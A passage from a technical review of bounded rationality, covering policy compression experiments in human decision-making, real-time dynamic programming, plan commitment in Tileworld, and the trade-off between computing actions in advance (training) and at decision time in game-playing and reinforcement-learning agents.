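The second task is a cleaner test because participants' preference between the rewarded keys couldn't affect their reward. One key earned a reward for all three images, and two of the images had a second key that also always earned one. Participants favoured the shared key over the second key, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34. They also earned more reward than in the control block, while using slightly less complex policies.

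The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. The same key was best for two of the three images, and with less time participants pressed it more often for the third image, where it was wrong (effect size 0.32). Their other mistakes did not change significantly. Policy complexity and reward both fell, with effect sizes of about 0.5.

Neither a standard learning model nor one with a separate working memory predicts these preferences. But most participants earned less than the maximum reward possible at their policy complexity, so compression cannot be the whole explanation. Lai and Gershman suggest that movement habits, for example, could also make people repeat keys.

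People may also save effort by limiting which actions they consider. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) model the choice of which actions to consider as a second problem that people solve alongside the choice of action. They conclude from an experiment that people may simplify even easy tasks this way.

### A fixed limit or a rising price

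People might use simple policies because they have a fixed capacity for information, or because each bit takes effort to use and they decide how many to use. They might also be in a hurry, since a slow answer delays the next chance to earn.

Liu, Gershman and Bari tried to separate these in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (2025). In their first experiment, 97 people matched four images to four keys in three-minute blocks, with a pause of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds after each trial. The pause matters because people want more reward per second. Suppose a careful answer takes 1 second and earns a reward of 0.7 on average, while a quick one takes half a second and earns 0.5. Without a pause, quick answers earn 1 per second and careful ones 0.7. With a two-second pause, careful answers earn 0.23 per second and quick ones 0.20.

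Participants used more complex policies when the pauses were longer. If they had a fixed capacity and always used it in full, the complexity would not have changed. However, their policies were still simpler than the ones that would have earned the most per second, which suggests that lost time was not their only reason to avoid complexity.

Three further experiments, with 99, 153 and 119 people, varied the number of images and the size of the reward. In all four experiments, a model with no penalty for mental effort predicted far too much complexity. A model with a penalty proportional to complexity did better, and one with an added squared term, which allowed each extra bit to raise the penalty by more than the last, did best. The researchers scored each model on observations left out of the fitting, which guards against favouring the squared term merely for its flexibility. They had registered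 their behavioural predictions in advance but added the models of mental effort afterwards.

Parker (2025), in *Suboptimal human decision making reflects efficient information*, analysed tasks in which people predicted the winner of a horse race or guessed which jar beads came from. Many people, though not all, were as accurate as the information they took in allowed, and the proportion varied between experiments.

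### Charging for each step of a plan

Pressing a key in response to an image takes almost no planning. Resource-rational analysis, which treats human behaviour as the best use of limited cognitive resources, also covers longer problems, where it can penalize computations directly.

In 2022, psychologists at Princeton University and three other institutions tested such a model with a computer game. The player moves a spider through a web for three steps and collects a reward or penalty at each place, which is −10, −5, 5 or 10 with equal probability. These values are hidden, but before moving, the player can click on a place to reveal its value. Each click represents one step of thinking ahead and brings a three-second wait.

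Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average, so a player who reveals a 5 or a 10 should take that route, and one who reveals a penalty should take another. If the player stops after one click, that click is worth (10 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 3.75. A player following the best strategy makes no clicks if each costs more than 3.75. For lower costs, the psychologists calculated whether to stop or where best to click next after every possible set of revealed numbers.

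The 95 players in the first experiment earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. They mostly explored whichever route looked best so far, as the best strategy usually does. They gave too little weight to how far that route was ahead of the next best one when they decided to stop.

A second experiment, with 298 players, varied where on a route the extreme numbers could appear. When they could appear only on the first step, the best strategy was to check the first step of each route, and players tended to do that. Players tended to follow one route all the way when the extremes were at the end. The model of the best strategy predicted behaviour better than combinations of familiar shortcuts in seven of the eight environments tested across four experiments.

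In a version where people could click anywhere and the numbers were equally variable throughout, they also had a habit of following paths in order. They looked at a place after looking at the one leading to it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the model's best strategy, though this did them little harm. The game leaves out much of what makes planning hard, since revealed numbers stay on the screen and nothing unexpected happens after the spider starts to move.

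### Information is not computing time

The policy complexity that policy compression penalizes can be a very poor measure of computation. In Halpern and Pass's game about prime numbers, the correct answers for 100-bit numbers carry only 0.19 bits of information because so few of the numbers are prime, and this figure stays the same however long a program takes to find the answers. A program that sees one of 256 symbols and presses the matching key has a policy complexity of 8 bits but needs only a simple lookup.

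Ortega and Braun leave for future work the question of how their costs relate to the time and memory an algorithm needs. Lai and Gershman likewise distinguish policy complexity from the number of operations an algorithm needs. They do report that people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across their tasks. But those tasks were lookups, where one would expect time and information to increase together. Even there, response times sometimes fell during learning while policy complexity rose, so Lai and Gershman had to add a second term for how undecided a person was between the keys.

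Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, propose adding that term to the cost. Always pressing the same key and pressing four keys at random both have zero complexity, but the random policy presumably takes more memory. They therefore add a penalty for the randomness that remains once the state is known, weighted by a number η between 0 and 1. This multiplies the exponent in the choice rule by 1/(1 − η). With an even default and β at 1, raising η from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of the better action from 0.73 to 0.88. The proposal brings the theory closer to that of Halpern and Pass, who allowed a penalty for randomising. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet tested it on new data.

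A more direct approach is to penalize the computations themselves, as the spider game does. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* applies this to subgoals, modelling people as choosing the ones that reduce the computation needed to plan individual actions. The penalty then depends on which planning algorithm the researcher assumes, a dependence the information measure was meant to avoid.

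### Finding the trade-off is also costly

Calculating the best compromise between reward and deliberation is harder than just looking for the best action. The spider's web has 17 places, but the problem of choosing where to click next has more than four billion states. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has a similar difficulty because it sums over every state of the world, including those a bounded agent was supposed to ignore.

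Ortega and Braun reply that the agent must not reason about its limits, which avoids the regress of metareasoning. The agent draws options at random from its default, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. Only an observer describes the result as a trade-off. In the two-action example, an agent that draws twice finds the better action with probability 0.75, close to the 0.73 that the formula gives when β is 1.

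The formula and the sampling process provably agree more and more closely as the number of draws increases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with enough draws both almost always pick the best option. It provides little information about the interesting case, an agent that can make only a few draws.

An agent can also learn a good compromise without summing over all states, though this may take many trials. In Lai and Gershman's model, the agent subtracts log(π(a | s)/P(a)) from a scaled reward after each action and adjusts its policy accordingly. If it presses a key with probability 0.9 for this image and 0.5 overall, it subtracts log 1.8, or 0.59.

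Evolution could also do the optimisation, so that people are born with good ways of allocating effort. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that this problem is intractable too, for resource-rational analysis and for two rival approaches. Evolution may still have found useful compromises in the situations our ancestors met, but the proof undermines the assumption that those compromises are optimal. Researchers rely on that assumption to derive predictions without knowing the mechanism.

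### Costs that could fit any behaviour

If the default can be chosen freely, the model can fit any behaviour, as Halpern and Pass's games can when the penalties are chosen freely. For example, if someone takes one route to work 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, setting the default to those percentages and β to zero fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it.

Policy compression prevents this by tying the default to how often a person takes each action overall, so its prediction that people would prefer a shared key could have failed. Lai and Gershman also fitted one set of parameters to each person across all three tasks, so they could not adjust the penalty on information from one task to the next. The spider model has one main parameter, the penalty for a click. The psychologists compared its predictions with those of 48 combinations of shortcuts on choices they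 had not used to fit the models.

The theory can still be adjusted when it doesn't fit the evidence. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that people sometimes prefer more complex policies, for example in games without explicit rewards, where control over the game may be satisfying in itself. The last experiment by Liu and colleagues had a related problem. In one block, a correct answer usually paid 0.025 cents and a wrong one 0.024, so getting every trial right would have earned less than a tenth of a cent more than getting every trial wrong. Someone who found using information at all burdensome should have ignored the images, but participants still attended to them. To fit the results, the researchers assumed that people valued a correct answer at 75 per cent of what it was worth in the other block, where it usually paid 2.5 cents.

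## Whether to work out actions in advance or when they are needed

An agent with limited computation can also choose when to compute. It can compute actions in advance and store them, or compute each action when it reaches the relevant state. Computing in advance takes memory, and the agent works out some actions for states it never reaches. Waiting delays each action, and the agent may repeat the same calculation every time it returns to a state.

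Suppose preparing a policy takes P seconds of computation, looking up an action takes ℓ seconds, and computing an action from scratch takes d seconds. Over N decisions, preparing uses less computation in total if

P + Nℓ < Nd, which means N > P/(d − ℓ)

In the grid with ten doors, searching from each of the 102,400 states would take nearly three hours at a tenth of a second per search. If lookups take almost no time, the table saves computation only after 102,400 decisions, or about 5,700 trips of 18 moves. An agent could also search only when it reaches a new state, then store the answer. This would never take more searches than filling in the whole table, and would usually take far fewer.

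The formula treats a second of preparation as equal to a second of delay, but the two often aren't equal. A designer can prepare a table overnight on a large computer and copy it into a thousand robots, while a robot that is about to fall over has no time to search. Schoppers defended universal plans because they are fast, and Ginsberg objected to their size. But an agent that computes its actions when they are needed knows which state it is in, can use the latest information about the world, and can reuse its memory. A chess program, for example, can't store an estimate for every position, but it can store estimates for the millions of positions it examines from the current one and clear them before the next move.

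### Policies that cover their own consequences

Preparing in advance does not have to mean preparing for every state. Let C be the set of states for which a partial policy π has an action, together with any goal states, where the agent can stop. The policy is closed from a starting state s₀ if s₀ is in C and

whenever s is in C and p(s′ | s, π(s)) > 0, s′ is also in C

An agent that starts in s₀ and follows π can never leave C, because each action it takes leads only to states in C. Therefore π always gives it an action, and its return doesn't depend on anything outside C.

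Anyone who has an optimal complete policy can cut it down to a closed one. They start with s₀, add every state that the policy's action there could lead to, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. Then they delete the policy's entries for all other states. The agent behaves exactly as before, so it still earns the best possible return. If there are several possible starting states, they begin with all of them.

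In the open grid, a closed policy from the starting corner needs only 18 entries, but chance can make it much larger. If any move may slip to either side, a move right can end one cell up and a move up can end one cell to the right. An agent that only tries to move right or up could then reach any cell, so its closed policy needs all 99 entries.

Whether a policy is closed also depends on the model used to check it. If someone moves the agent in a way the model doesn't allow for, the agent may land in a state for which it has no action. And in games where other players respond to what the agent would do in unreached states, a closed policy leaves out actions that affect the return.

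Cutting down a complete policy saves memory but not computation, because someone has to find the complete policy first. To save computation as well, an agent needs a way to reject an action without solving every state that could follow it.

### Real-time dynamic programming

Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, developed such a method for problems where the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. The agent keeps an estimate J(s) of the remaining cost from each state, and improves its estimates over many trials. Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, break a trial into six steps:

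1. Start in s₀.
2. For each action a in the current state s, calculate Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × J(s′), where c(s, a) is the cost of the action.
3. Choose the action with the lowest Q, breaking ties at random.
4. Replace J(s) with that Q.
5. Move to a next state, drawn according to its probability.
6. Stop at the goal. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

For example, a courier can leave a depot by an east road or a west road, and each takes 1 minute to the next junction. The courier initially estimates that the rest of the trip takes 1 minute from the east junction and 4 from the west one. The estimated total is 2 minutes by the east road and 5 by the west, so the courier goes east and stores 2 minutes as its estimate from the depot. At the east junction, the rest of the trip turns out to take 2 minutes, so the courier stores 2 there. On the next trial, the estimated total is 3 minutes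 by the east road and still 5 by the west. The courier goes east again and stores 3 for the depot, and after that nothing changes. The courier never has to consider the streets beyond the west junction, even if there are thousands of them.

This works only if the estimate of 4 is not too high. If the rest of the trip from the west junction really took 1 minute, the west route would take 2 minutes, and the courier would never find out. An estimate that is too low does less harm, because it leads the courier to the west junction, where the next trial corrects it. Researchers call an estimate of travel time admissible if it is never higher than the true time. For a car, the time needed to drive the straight-line distance at top speed is an admissible estimate.

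Barto and colleagues proved that the trials converge, with probability one, to a policy that is optimal in every state it can reach from the start. The proof assumes admissible estimates, positive costs, and at least one policy that is sure to reach the goal, but it does not require the agent to visit every state.

### The racetrack experiments

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to drive round a bend as quickly as possible. The state consists of the car's position and its speed in two directions. Each step incurs a penalty of 1, and a car that hits the edge of the track goes back to the starting line.

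The car can reach 9,115 states from the starting line, but only 599 of them (6.6 per cent) are relevant, meaning that the car can reach them while driving optimally. The baseline was value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values stop changing.

| | Value iteration | Real-time dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 28 sweeps | 4,000 trials |
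| Updates | 252,784 | 127,600 |
| Steps to finish the course | 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |

Real-time dynamic programming updated 80.5 per cent of the states ten times or fewer, and 98.5 per cent of them 100 times or fewer. It never updated about 290 states, or 3.2 per cent.

The method halved the number of updates, but it still visited nearly 97 per cent of the states to find a policy that needs fewer than 7 per cent of them. The halving also somewhat overstates its advantage, because value iteration already had a nearly optimal policy after 15 sweeps, or 136,725 updates, only 7 per cent more than the method used. Value iteration continued because it stops only when the values settle, and checking the policy earlier would have taken extra computation.

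Updating states along the agent's own path can even be slower in the end. On randomly generated problems with 1,000 states, updates along simulated paths produced better policies at first, but uniform updates later overtook them. By then the commonly visited states already had accurate values, so updating them again did not help. With 10,000 states and only one possible result for each action, updates along paths had a large advantage that lasted much longer.

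The original method also has no definite stopping point, so Bonet and Geffner added one. After a trial, their program collects the states that the current policy could reach from the start and checks that each state's estimate satisfies the Bellman equation within a small tolerance. The policy never leads outside these states, so the program can ignore all others.

They used slightly modified racetracks, one of which had 172,216 reachable states. Ordinary value iteration, which also covered unreachable combinations of position and speed, could not solve that track on their computer. It solved the track when they restricted it to reachable states, but real-time dynamic programming was still faster. They warn that this restriction often doesn't help, because in many problems the agent can reach every state.

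### Growing a policy outwards

Another algorithm, LAO*, builds a graph of states outwards from the start. In each round, it finds states at the edge of the graph that its current best policy could reach, adds the states that follow them, and recalculates the values. It stops when the best policy no longer leads to any unexplored states at the edge, which means the policy is closed. As Röger and Keller (2018) point out in *Planning and Optimization*, value iteration gives a complete policy, while LAO* gives one that an agent can execute from a particular start. LAO* also needs admissible estimates of the states' values.

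Envelope planning, which Thomas Dean and colleagues developed in the 1990s, produces an early answer by giving up closure, so the agent may reach states its policy doesn't cover. The planner begins with the states along one path to the goal and treats all other states as a single bad state. It finds a policy for this small envelope, then adds outside states for as long as time allows. If the agent reaches a state outside the envelope, it must plan again, so the method combines actions worked out in advance with computation at decision time.

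McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon (2005) say that all these algorithms are appealing because, in many realistic problems, only a small fraction of the states matter for getting from the start to the goal. The algorithms help much less where chance or an opponent can take the agent to almost any state.

### How often to reconsider a plan

A plan that an agent has already made is stored work too, and the agent has to decide when to redo it. Bratman thought that agents should be reluctant to reconsider their plans, and researchers used Tileworld to test how reluctant. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette described a simulated robot that carries tiles around a grid and drops them into holes for points. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear, even while the robot is thinking. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control reasoning to depend on the environment,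 so they let the experimenter adjust both the environment and how the robot controls its reasoning.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents could do better because they dropped plans that had become pointless.

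In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The robot now had to refuel, could build stockpiles, and earned more for a tile whose shape matched its hole, so it had more to reason about. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times.

The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Both agents usually had enough time to think in the slowest world, and both failed at nearly everything in the fastest. Commitment helped most in between, where new options kept interrupting the least committed agent and it lost valuable time considering them. Beyond a certain point, more commitment made no difference.

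These results favour keeping prepared plans, at least while thinking is slow compared with the rate of change.

### Playing with and without search

Board games are the best-known test of decision-time computation, because a program can usually spend seconds or minutes on a move. The simplest method is a rollout. For each legal move, the program plays many simulated games to the end using a fixed policy, then makes the move with the best average result. Rollouts improve the policy only in the current position. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* contrasts this with dynamic programming, which improves a policy by sweeping through the whole state space. In backgammon, rollouts cut the error rate of some players to a fifth or less.

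The classic comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 Elo points, the weaker player should win about one game in 210,000, a rate too low to measure directly.

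The network alone was still about as strong as the earlier version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. However, AlphaGo Zero's network had learned to imitate moves chosen by search in millions of practice games. Its play without search therefore still depended on search done in advance, and its weights stored what it had learned from that search.

Chess networks show how much can be worked out in advance. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would score each move. Without searching, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position.

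Stockfish rated about 15 billion moves to prepare the training data, at a twentieth of a second each, or 24 years on one processor. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so rating them all during a game would take 1.5 seconds. On these figures, rating moves in advance saves computation only after the network has played 500 million moves, even before counting the computation needed to train and run it.

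Search has remained useful in more recent work. John Schultz and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play board games and added search in two ways. In one, a separate program ran the search and used the model to evaluate positions. In the other, the model wrote out the search as text before choosing a move. Both methods improved its results, and the model reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster does.

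The second method also shows that a network can do something like search internally, without a separate search program. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning inside a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards alone. That network ran the same layers several times before each move, so it could use more computation without more parameters.

### A theorem about extra computation

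Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, ask what such extra computation can achieve. They treat a policy as a program that reads a state of n bits and chooses one of two actions within a limited number of steps. Their Policy Hierarchy Theorem compares two such limits, g(n) and t(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). For example, if g(n) is n log n and t(n) is n², the limits for a state of 1,000 bits are about 10,000 and 1,000,000 steps.

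According to the theorem, there is a Markov decision process in which an optimal policy needs at most a constant multiple of t(n) steps, while every policy limited to g(n) steps does worse by as large a margin as one likes. The theorem assumes that the process is deterministic, that policies run on a single-tape Turing machine, and that the limits are easy to compute. It also assumes that no policy's program is longer than a fixed length K, which can be large but must be long enough to fit the optimal policy.

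The proof constructs a world in which every fast policy eventually makes a mistake. Each state contains the description of a program, followed by padding that makes the state longer. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would do in that state. A slow policy can simulate the program and do the opposite. But a fast policy is also a program, so it eventually reaches a state that contains its own description, where any action it takes is wrong. The limit K is needed because longer programs take more time per step to simulate. With K fixed, the same amount of padding works against all the fast policies.

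Each episode lasts one decision. The correct action earns 0 and the wrong one loses R. The proof guarantees that a fast policy is wrong only when it receives its own description, which happens with probability 1/(2^(K+1) − 2). If K is 1,000 bits, that is about one episode in 2 × 10^301. The margin can be arbitrarily large only because R can be, so the theorem establishes that extra computation at decision time can be indispensable, but not that it often is.

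A second theorem bears more directly on whether to work out actions in advance. In its environment, each correct action removes one bit of padding, a wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and the agent earns R once the padding is gone. The training tasks are short and finite in number, so a fast policy can store all the correct actions and do as well as the optimal policy. But it fails on infinitely many longer tasks, which a slower program can handle by computing the actions when they are needed.

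Ghugare and colleagues add that when computation is limited, we can no longer assume that some deterministic policy is optimal. Limited computation may act like limited observation, because a policy that can't work out what a state implies is limited in much the same way as one that can't observe the state. They suggest that this could explain why giving an agent memory sometimes improves results even when it observes the full state.

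### Repeating the same layer

For their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues designed a small recurrent network. It keeps a list of numbers c, which are all zero at first. At each step, it reads the encoded state together with c, and produces a proposed new value I and a weight f between 0 and 1 for each number. The basic update is

c′ = f × c + (1 − f) × I

For example, if c is 0.2, I is 0.8 and f is 0.75, the new value is 0.35. The network also adds the previous value back after each step. It repeats the step a set number of times with the same parameters, and a final layer turns the result into an action or a value. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one but need no more parameters.

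They tested it on 31 tasks. Six were grid puzzles. In some, the agent carries boxes to target squares, and in the rest it has to match a target pattern by pressing switches, each of which flips its neighbours. The other 25 involved navigating mazes or moving objects, and the agent had to learn them from recorded behaviour.

In the harder box and object-moving tasks, success was up to ten times as high with ten steps as with one. Gains in navigation were slight, and performance in the grid puzzles often peaked at five steps.

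For the six grid puzzles, they also compared the ten-step network with two others. A plain network had about as many parameters but used less computation. A residual network, which has separate parameters for every layer, had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. These are the final success rates on the training tasks, in per cent:

| Task | Recurrent, ten steps | Residual | Plain |
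|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, neighbouring quarters of the board | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.5 |
| Four boxes, neighbouring quarters of the board | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Switches, 3 × 3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Switches, 4 × 5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The residual network roughly matched the recurrent one on the first two tasks, though it learned them more slowly, and it failed completely on the largest switch puzzle. It used the most computation and never did better, so these results don't show that more computation always helps. Repetition with shared parameters probably suits puzzles that one can solve by repeating the same operation. The design of the repeated block also mattered, because the extra steps helped much less when Ghugare and colleagues repeated a residual block instead of their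 own.

They then tested the networks on tasks that needed more moves than any in training, such as carrying boxes to the opposite quarter of the board after practising only between neighbouring quarters. The recurrent network beat the plain network on all of these tasks and beat the residual network on four. This agrees with the second theorem, although the theorem is about an artificial world and doesn't predict how these networks would do.

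Most of the benefit of extra computation seems to come from what the network can compute, not from the better experience that a better player collects. To separate the two, they trained passive agents on data that other agents had collected. A passive agent with five steps did very well when trained on data from a one-step agent, even though the one-step agent itself had performed poorly. A passive agent with one step, trained on data from a five-step agent, did worse than a one-step agent that collected its own data.

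The experimenters set the number of steps beforehand, and the network used the same number in every state. They also measured where more steps would be worthwhile, by calculating how much return the agent loses if it uses one step instead of five for its next few moves. In the task with four boxes in neighbouring quarters, the loss was greatest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. An agent that adjusted its number of steps could save computation near the end.

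*Dynamic Control in Path Planning with Real Time Heuristic Search* (2007) describes path-planning programs that choose at each step how far ahead to search. Working out the best search depth in advance for every state would take too long, so one version does it for groups of states and stores the results. This version therefore works out in advance how much to compute, but not which action to take.

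### Comparing equal amounts of computation

None of these experiments compares computation done in advance with computation done at decision time while keeping the total the same. AlphaGo Zero had the same training with and without search, so the version that searched used more computation overall. Ghugare and colleagues gave their networks equal amounts of experience, but a ten-step network does more work at every training update as well as at every decision. The racetrack results favour preparing for fewer states over preparing for all of them, but both methods prepare in advance, so the results don't show whether planning during the race would have been better.

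Andy Jones came closest to the right comparison in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many agents of the AlphaZero type to play the board game Hex. He found that ten times as much training allowed an agent to reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. If this holds throughout, then for a given strength, the total computation D spent on decisions is proportional to T^(−1.18), where T is the training computation and 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. The sum T + D is smallest when a small increase in T saves exactly as much in D, which happens when

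T = 1.18 × D

The agent that reaches a given strength with the least total computation would therefore do about 54 per cent of that computation in training and 46 per cent during play. The number of moves it will play changes how long it should train and how much it should search on each move, but not this split.

Jones made his comparison on small boards in Hex, a game with fixed rules, so training never goes out of date. To settle the matter more generally, researchers would have to repeat the comparison in worlds with different proportions of unfamiliar states, with limits on memory and time per action, and with some agents that choose how long to think. If agents that did nearly all their computing in training still performed best when most states were new, that would be strong evidence for preparing in advance even in worlds too large to cover in training. If the best split of computation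 moved from training towards decision time as unfamiliar states became more common, that would support Ginsberg's preference for planning.
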